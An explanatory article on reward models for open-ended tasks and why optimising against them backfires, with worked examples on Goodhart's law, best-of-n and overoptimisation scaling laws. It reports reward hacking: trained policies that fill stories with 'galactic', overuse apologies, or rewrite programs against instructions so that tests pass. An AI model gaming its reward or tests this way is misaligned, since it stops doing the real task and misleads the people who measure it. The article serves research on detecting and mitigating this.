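# Can a reward model be good enough for open-ended tasks if optimising against it makes it unreliable?

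## What is a reward model, and why do open-ended tasks need one?

A reward model is a program trained to predict, as a number, how highly people would rate a piece of text. Companies that build language models use reward models in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system's outputs are scored and it becomes more likely to produce those that score well. In mathematics and much of programming, an automatic check can supply the score. No such check exists for open-ended tasks such as writing a short story, giving advice or replying to someone in distress, so a reward model scores the output in place of a human judge. The weakness is that training raises the score, which only approximates what people value.

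Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write short stories against a scorer that was good by the usual measure. When given two human-written stories for the same prompt, the scorer rated the one readers preferred higher 78% of the time. Its scores for the model's stories kept rising over 200 steps of training. But on a separate benchmark, where another language model grades 96 stories against 22 criteria, the model's score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

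A four-point drop in one machine grader's scores would be weak evidence by itself. The collapse onto a single theme is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it by counting a word. Baldo and colleagues also saw the same rise and fall when they trained a model to reply to counselling patients. In that experiment, scores from three different language models grading the same conversations all showed the decline.

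The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, and *true quality* is what the designers want the output to have. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve true quality. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers true quality, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

### How training on a reward works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and these probabilities determine how likely each possible whole output is. A model viewed as assigning probabilities to outputs is called a *policy*, and training changes those probabilities.

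In each step of the story experiment, the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the scorer scored every story. The training program then calculated each story's advantage by subtracting the average score of the 16 stories for that prompt from the story's score. For example, if there were only four stories and they scored 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average would be 2 and the advantages would be +1, 0, 0 and −1. The program then adjusted the policy's parameters to make stories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the next step started from the adjusted policy.

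This procedure is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it is a policy-gradient method. It updates the model in the same way regardless of why a story scored well. If stories containing "galactic" score slightly above their group's average, each step makes the word slightly more common, and the effect compounds over 200 steps.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

The same loop works with any source of reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes how tasks with checkable answers are scored. The reward is 1 if the output matches the known solution or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. If the answer key is correct, a policy can't get the reward by making a wrong answer persuasive. Such rewards are now standard for reasoning and code, and Baldo and colleagues note that policies can be trained on them for much longer than on reward models.

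Even when tests can check a program, they cover only part of what people want. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it only for passing the tests, it learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, against its instructions. The repairs worked, but a programmer who wanted one line changed would get back a program they didn't recognise.

In an open-ended task, where no test, proof or answer key can check the answer, that uncovered part is nearly everything. Such tasks make up 56.4% of real use, according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025).

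Human judges could in principle supply the reward directly, but they would have too much to read. The story experiment used 512 stories a step for 200 steps, or 102,400 stories. If each were 550 words, the average length of the human-written stories in the scorer's test set, the judges would have to read more than 50 million words for one training run, and each new batch would have to wait until they had finished the last. A reward model lets developers collect human judgements once and reuse them.

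### Fitting a reward model to human choices

Developers usually collect those judgements as comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or rate one on a scale. The story scorer comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which took its comparisons from a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote on them. *LitBench* kept pairs in which the later story had clearly more votes, so that longer exposure could not explain its lead. That left 43,827 pairs for training the scorer and 2,480 for testing it.

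To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives each output *y* a score *r(y)* and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose story A scores 3 and story B scores 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a reader prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The training program starts with a pretrained language model that has an added layer to output a single number, and adjusts it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the story people chose, so a confident mistake gets a larger penalty than a hesitant one. In the example, the penalty is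 0.31 if readers chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 12 has no meaning by itself, but the gap between two scores does, and we can use it to estimate how wrong the story scorer became. Baldo and colleagues did a second training run in which a language model kept adding penalties for tricks it detected. Late in training, the scorer gave stories from the unpenalised run an average of 12.19 and those from the penalised run 10.93. If the scores were accurate, this gap of 1.26 would mean that a reader would prefer the unpenalised story 78% of the time. But the penalised run did better on the outside benchmark, with 60.8 against 56.0.

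A reward model learns to favour whatever features go along with being preferred, whether or not its designers want them rewarded. In the raw Reddit data, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues thought to look for this bias, so they could correct it by removing pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A scorer they fitted without that correction strongly favoured the longer story in most cases.

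They also tested the finished scorer on new stories written by language models, the kind of text a policy produces in training, asking 46 people to compare its top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. The scorer was still useful on machine-written text, where the best off-the-shelf language model did no better than chance, but the margin is narrow given that the two stories came from opposite ends of its ranking.

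### How often people agree with one another

A scorer that matches human choices 78% of the time agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. With two options, chance agreement is 50%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports about 73% agreement for comparisons of summaries. Agreement among the researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, two summaries sampled from the same trained policy, and rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. The hard pairs matter most here because GRPO ranks several outputs of one policy against each other.

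Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time overall, and more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. For emotionally sensitive conversations, *AttuneBench* (2026) found mean agreement of 57.6% across three raters, and one pair of raters agreed no more often than if both had guessed at random.

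A model fitted to such labels could exceed the 71.4% that the research-report paper treats as a practical ceiling, because a scorer can be a better guide to the group than any one member is. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a scorer that always sided with the majority would match an individual expert about 86% of the time in the same data. The figures do rule out accuracy close to 100%, since people simply differ on some of the choices a reward model gets "wrong".

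### Two ways to optimise, and how to measure them

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes *n* outputs, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy-gradient training described above instead changes the policy so that a single output tends to score well. Both methods favour outputs that the reward model scores highly, and comparing them requires a common measure of how strongly each optimises against the reward model.

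That measure is usually the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) between the new policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs *y* drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Many training methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so moving further from the starting policy only helps if the reward rises by more than the penalty.

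For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let *u* be the fraction of the original policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For a single random draw, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n raises that output's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the new density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

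At n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. This means that the output the user sees is typically about 370 times as probable under best-of-1,000 as under the original policy. The number of draws needed to go further grows quickly, and even a million draws reach only 12.8 nats. Policy-gradient training isn't limited in this way, which is one reason it can move a policy so far from the text on which the scorer was fitted.

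Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long quoted as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n can return the good output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The bound is close when the policy is unlikely to write the same output twice, as with stories of several hundred words.

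### Judges and rubrics

Developers can also get rewards without fitting a scorer, by prompting a general-purpose language model to grade or compare outputs. A model used this way is called a *language-model judge*, and the best one in the LitBench tests matched readers' choices 73% of the time. Developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of written and usually weighted criteria, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. With or without a rubric, the policy still trains against an approximation, and a rubric covers only the criteria its writers thought to include.

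### What "good enough" could mean

Whether a reward model is good enough depends on how much optimisation it has to withstand, and three standards are worth keeping apart.

A reward model is *reliable without limit* if training can push its score to the maximum without lowering true quality. No bad text can get a top score, including kinds of text that no rater has seen, though the model may misrank mediocre stories. The LitBench scorer failed this standard within 200 training steps.

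A reward model is *reliable within a budget* if optimising against it raises true quality up to a stated limit, measured in nats, training steps or samples drawn. This standard is much easier for a reward model to meet, but the developer has to know when to stop. Baldo and colleagues could find where their story writer's quality peaked because they graded it at intervals with an outside benchmark, though any such benchmark for an open-ended task is also a fallible judge.

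The remaining standard, *reliable with renewal*, applies to a series of repaired or retrained reward models that together keep true quality rising, even if each would mislead the policy if left in place. Baldo and colleagues had mixed results here. They refitted their counselling scorer with about 15,000 extra pairs, each comparing a good reply with one that showed a habit the policy had exploited. The new scorer matched human choices about as often as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits. Continual repair worked better. When they repeated the search for new tricks every five steps, the story writer peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, still above anything it reached with the unrepaired scorer.

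## How can optimisation make a reward model unreliable?

Optimisation can make a reward model unreliable by changing the outputs it has to score. The reward model's weights stay fixed in an ordinary training run, so a given story would get the same score at the end as at the start. At first, the policy's outputs may resemble the text that developers used to train the reward model. Optimisation then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The average error on the policy's outputs can therefore grow even though the error on each individual output stays the same.

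*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently produced apologies because they raised its reward, and the training run collapsed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this problem the reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs. Collecting more data of the same kind may not close the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the data come from the starting model's outputs. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit them best where it has the most examples, and optimisation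 moves the policy towards outputs unlike those examples.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. He restated it in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006), writing that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities.

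Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, makes a similar argument about social statistics. The more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors who gave children extra teaching in Texarkana were paid according to how much the children's test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but lost this value once the scores became the goal. The scores could stop reflecting what the children knew even if the test didn't change.

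Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal:

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing a high proxy score also means choosing lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players.
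- *Extremal.* Optimisation reaches extreme cases that differ from those in which people observed the connection. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, and its readings then no longer predict damage in the usual way.
- *Causal.* Someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching anybody anything. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example for reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and padding will then raise the score without adding information.
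- *Adversarial.* Another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as the Texarkana contractors did. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models too weak to do this, whereas Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe current models as able to reason about how they are evaluated.

These effects often occur together. A policy that pads its answers exploits a causal mistake, and if the answers become far longer than any in the training data, the problem is also extremal. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can arise in best-of-n, where the policy never changes. Their consequences are very different, as a small worked example shows.

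### What noise does by itself

As a made-up example, suppose that the quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the output chosen by best-of-100 scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, on average. That score is the sum of quality and noise, which have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half, or about 1.8 points. The reward model therefore overrates the chosen output by about 1.8 points on average, although its average error across all outputs is zero.

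Gao and colleagues give the general formula. For independent, normally distributed quality *Q* and noise *Z*, the expected quality of an output with score *s* is

E[Q | score = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[Q] − E[Z]) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. In the example it is 1/2. If the noise had a variance of 3, the fraction would be 1/4, and an output scoring 4 points above average would be only 1 point better than average. This is regression to the mean, which also makes the children of very tall parents shorter than their parents on average.

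The fraction is positive whenever quality varies, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. With this kind of noise, optimisation improves expected quality by less than the scores suggest, but can't reduce it. Gao and colleagues do see quality fall as the proxy reward rises, and conclude that something else must be responsible. The result depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme quality, the highest-scoring outputs can get worse as their scores rise.

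The same shortfall appears outside reward modelling. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that try several changes and keep the one with the best measured result, and identifies it with the "optimizer's curse" from decision theory. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional effects are the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for them. In the example, a developer could halve every score to get an unbiased estimate of quality. But this leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n would still return the same output. The developer would have a realistic expectation of that output's quality, but would need a less noisy reward model to get a better one.

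### What a rare overrated output does

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but a score of 10, while the other 999 follow the same distributions as before. In story writing, the flawed outputs might share a trick that the reward model greatly overrates. An ordinary output would have to be seven standard deviations above the mean to score 10, so best-of-n almost always returns a flawed output when its *n* draws include one. The chance that they include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

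| Outputs drawn (n) | Score, noise only | Quality, noise only | Chance of drawing a flawed output | Score with the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

At *n* = 1,000, for instance, there is a 37% chance of avoiding the flaw, in which case quality averages 2.29, and a 63% chance of getting −3. The expected quality is 0.37 × 2.29 − 0.63 × 3, or about −1.05. Expected quality peaks at roughly 1.4 when *n* is about 60. Overoptimisation begins after that point, as the score keeps rising while expected quality falls.

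With ten draws, the flaw has almost no effect. A developer who never went beyond 100 draws would still get a clear improvement over a single draw. This reward model is therefore reliable only if the number of draws is limited. Making the flaw rarer raises that limit. If it occurred once in a million outputs, the collapse would come after roughly a thousand times as many draws, which is only about 7 nats further in the KL measure.

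*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of a related failure that doesn't depend on rare outputs. An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of treatments of randomly assigned strength. The line can be arbitrarily accurate on average over the historical data. It is highest at the strongest treatment, so the analyst recommends that one, but its actual benefit is zero. Random assignment and testing the model on separate data don't prevent this, because the recommendation gives everyone a treatment for which the line is badly wrong.

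*Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Interpolated estimates, which fall between observations, tend to have moderate errors. Extrapolation goes beyond the observations, where the relationship may change abruptly with little warning. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to explain most of the falls in quality in their experiments. This is an interpretation, because they ruled out ordinary noise by argument and did not isolate the remaining causes.

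### Why test accuracy says little about rare errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a test set of compared pairs. In the example, quality and score have a correlation of 0.71 among ordinary outputs. If both are normally distributed, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the 78% that the LitBench story scorer achieved.

A test set of 2,480 random pairs, the size of LitBench's, would contain about five pairs with a flawed output. The reward model would get all five wrong, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 74.85%. This drop would be hard to notice, because random variation in a test set of this size is about 0.9 percentage points either way. If the test outputs came from people instead of the policy, the set might not contain the flaw.

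The reward model with higher test accuracy can even be the worse one to optimise against. Suppose a second scorer has noise with a variance of 2 and no rare flaw. It ranks only 70% of pairs correctly, so a developer comparing test results would reject it. But when each scorer selects the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws, the second scorer's selections have an average quality of about 1.9, compared with −1.05 for the more accurate scorer. This happens because the tests measure accuracy on typical outputs, while the result of selection depends on that one output in a thousand.

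Liu and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on existing comparisons can't guarantee good results after training. The reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will favour, and developers can't collect a random sample of those in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that developers look at examples with extreme rewards during training. This makes sensible use of limited human attention because overrated outputs gather at the top of the ranking. In the example, a reader who looked at the ten highest-scoring outputs out of 10,000 would probably see only flawed ones.

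### Which errors matter in policy-gradient training

Best-of-n returns an overrated output as soon as it draws one that outscores the rest. Policy-gradient training changes probabilities gradually, and there the effect of an error also depends on how likely the policy is to produce the output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability in this process. In the simplest version of their model, each output has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more probable. During training, the logit of output *y* changes at the rate

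π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. The difference r(y) − V is the output's advantage. A large advantage has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces the output.

In one of their simulations, an excellent output had a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8, and all the others −1. If the policy initially produces the excellent output once in 1,000 times and the mediocre one once in ten, its average reward is about −0.82. The excellent output has the larger advantage over that average, 1.82 against 1.62. But each output's logit grows in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.0018 for the excellent output and 0.16 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre output's logit grows about 90 times as fast.

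This can delay training for a long time. If the excellent output is rare enough at the start, its probability falls while the policy concentrates on the mediocre one. Once the policy produces almost only the mediocre output, the average reward is close to that output's reward, so the updates become tiny and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, even though the reward here is perfectly accurate.

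Some errors are therefore beneficial. When Shang and colleagues wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the excellent one. This suggests that a reward model for fiction might lead a policy to better stories sooner if it were unfairly harsh on competent but bland ones. The benefit depends on how similar the two outputs are. If they share many features, learning to produce the mediocre output can also make the excellent one more likely.

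Other errors are *benign*, meaning that they make almost no difference. One kind occurs when an output gets the wrong reward but that reward is still below the policy's initial average, so the output will generally lose probability anyway. With an initial average of −0.82, as in the simulation above, it hardly matters whether a dreadful story gets −1 or −0.9. The error does matter if the underrated output is the best one available.

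Errors on very improbable outputs are also benign in the analysis, because each output's influence is proportional to its probability. The theorem covers only a limited amount of training, however, so it doesn't contradict the example in which a flaw in one output out of 1,000 ruined the result. The maximum probability the theorem allows for misjudged outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. In the more general version of the model, an output also gains probability when other outputs with similar features have a positive advantage. Any particular story containing "galactic" is extremely improbable, but thousands of such stories can together make the word more common.

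The *harmful* errors come in two forms. If a bad output gets a higher reward than the best one, training can lead to reward hacking. If a bad output starts out more likely than the best one and gets an undeserved middling reward, the policy may stall there, just as it did at the mediocre output. In that case, training would stop improving the policy, but no one would see it exploiting an absurdly high score.

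These results rest on three simplifications. The policy's logits are a linear function of fixed features of each output, whereas a neural network learns its own features. The analysis uses exact averages over all possible outputs, while real training estimates them from samples. It also considers only one prompt, so it leaves out how learning from one prompt changes the answers to others.

Shang and colleagues therefore tested one of the predictions on a real language model. Each response had to follow two instructions, one of which might be to start with a verb. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both, although this pattern did not hold for every pair of instructions. Rubrics for open-ended tasks also usually give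 partial credit, so they might have the same effect.

They also measured how well accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four small language models, with one to three billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model served as the *gold reward*, whose scores stand in for true quality. For each language model, they ranked the 13 reward models by accuracy and by how much the gold reward rose in training, then compared the two rankings.

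The link was weak, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship) and was negative in some settings. Shang and colleagues then tried a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if all the rejected outputs still score below the policy's average. This usually predicted the results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, which counts against the explanation that the link is weak because accuracy gives too much weight to test outputs the policy would rarely write. This result is less informative about rare overrated outputs, which may not be in the test data.

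The gold reward is a learned scorer, so the exact correlations may partly reflect its errors. But Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a different gold reward, and when a GPT model judged the trained models' answers instead. Most of these comparisons measured accuracy on examples from the same data as the training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark for comparing reward models, predicted how well training would go much less well.

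## How far can a reward model be optimised against before quality falls?

A developer who knew where quality peaks could stop training there. Finding the peak means judging many outputs at many stages of optimisation, which is expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. Their proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of the gold model's choices between two responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that this difference in size imitates the real situation, because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

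Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with policy-gradient training, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

### The shape of the rise and fall

A simple curve described the gold score for each method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so that 4 nats gives *d* = 2 and 100 nats gives *d* = 10. If the starting policy's gold score is zero, the gold score after optimisation is approximately

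best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and it still fitted. The reinforcement-learning formula has a weaker basis. They chose it because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

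The formulas tell us where quality peaks. For reinforcement learning, the slope of R(d) is a − b·log d − b. Setting the slope to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1).

At that distance, a − b·log d* equals b, so the height of the peak is b·d*.

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.30. Quality then peaks at *d* = 10.3, with a gain of 3.1. If a better reward model lowered *b* to 0.25, the peak would move to *d* = 20.1, with a gain of 5.0. Cutting *b* by a sixth therefore roughly doubles the distance at which quality peaks. In the experiments, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the developer could train for about twice as long before quality fell.

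After the peak, the gain shrinks and reaches zero at log *d* = *a*/*b*, where *d* is about 2.7 times the peak distance. In the example with *b* = 0.30, a policy trained beyond *d* = 28 would be worse than it was before training.

A better reward model has a smaller effect on best-of-n. The best-of-n curve peaks at a/(2b), so the same cut in *b* moves the peak from 1.67 to 2.0, an increase of only 20%. That raises the number of draws at the peak from about 43 to about 147.

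A KL divergence that is safe for best-of-n can't be used as the limit for reinforcement learning, or vice versa. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a given gold score, and far more before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

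### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimised against further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while *b* fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Because *b* appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, even a modest fall moves the peak much further out. The experiment gives little reason to think this trend would continue until *b* reached zero, where the reward model would stay reliable however hard it was optimised against. The largest proxy already had half as many parameters as the gold model, and a proxy that copied the gold model exactly would have no errors to exploit, but with human preferences there is no such model to copy.

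Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on the Reddit votes in LitBench, then used its choices to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training raised the chosen story's probability relative to the other's. They then had the gold model compare stories from different training stages and runs, and used the results to give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess.

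Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and found that replacing its 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the policy's five best ratings from 1467 to 1630. On the chess rating scale, a player with a 163-point advantage wins about 72% of games. Using a judge larger than the policy can therefore improve the policy's results.

A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well it trained the policy. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges trained the policy to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

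Gao and colleagues also found that more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons of summaries by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

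The effect of the policy's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at comparable rates.

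In the story experiment, the effect of policy size depended on the judge. With verdict-only judges, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one's at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the records ended at about step 460. A developer who moves to a larger policy therefore can't assume the old stopping point is still safe.

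### How much extra comparisons can buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a clean formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues did not find. If developers have *M* comparisons and let the policy move at most *K* nats from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

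They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to their reward. The theorem states that no policy can improve on its average reward by more than

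σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

however cleverly the developers use the data.

The proof gives two ceilings on the gain, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. Responses with rewards far above average are rare, and a policy has to move a long way from its starting point to make them common. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive *t*. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since √K is the distance *d*, the ceiling is a straight line in *d*, much like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

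The other ceiling comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so picking one of the others would give an average reward. The best anyone could do is pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Substituting 2pM for N gives the formula, apart from the extra 1, which accounts for the option of picking an average response. Random labelling mistakes can't raise this ceiling, so it applies to noisy comparisons too.

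The table gives the ceiling when every response suits the prompt, so that *p* = 1.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget beyond which the ceiling stops rising | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.94σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.39σ |

Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 38%. If one response in 1,000 suited the prompt, a million comparisons would have the same ceiling as 1,000 do in the table. The theorem limits what the best possible use of the data can achieve, and doesn't describe how quality falls when a policy over-optimises a flawed proxy.

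Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable dataset can bring the gain close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which produces a complete ranking if the labels are noiseless. When the KL budget and the dataset are both large, choosing the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within that budget, gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Developers seldom collect comparisons this way.

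The proof's main weakness is its assumption that rewards are independent, which implies that comparing two stories reveals nothing about a third. Reward models are useful because they learn patterns, such as a preference for coherent plots, that apply to stories nobody has compared. The probability *p* loosely represents this kind of generalisation, but the proof doesn't establish a ceiling for real reward models, so the case for one depends on the experiments.

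Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged them in 300 pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on ten different amounts of this data, starting from 600 comparisons, and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. They then recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of responses.

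A constant plus a multiple of √(log M) fitted these peaks closely. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was between 97% and 99% with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The fit remained good when a reweighting of the same responses, which imitates KL-penalised training, replaced best-of-n.

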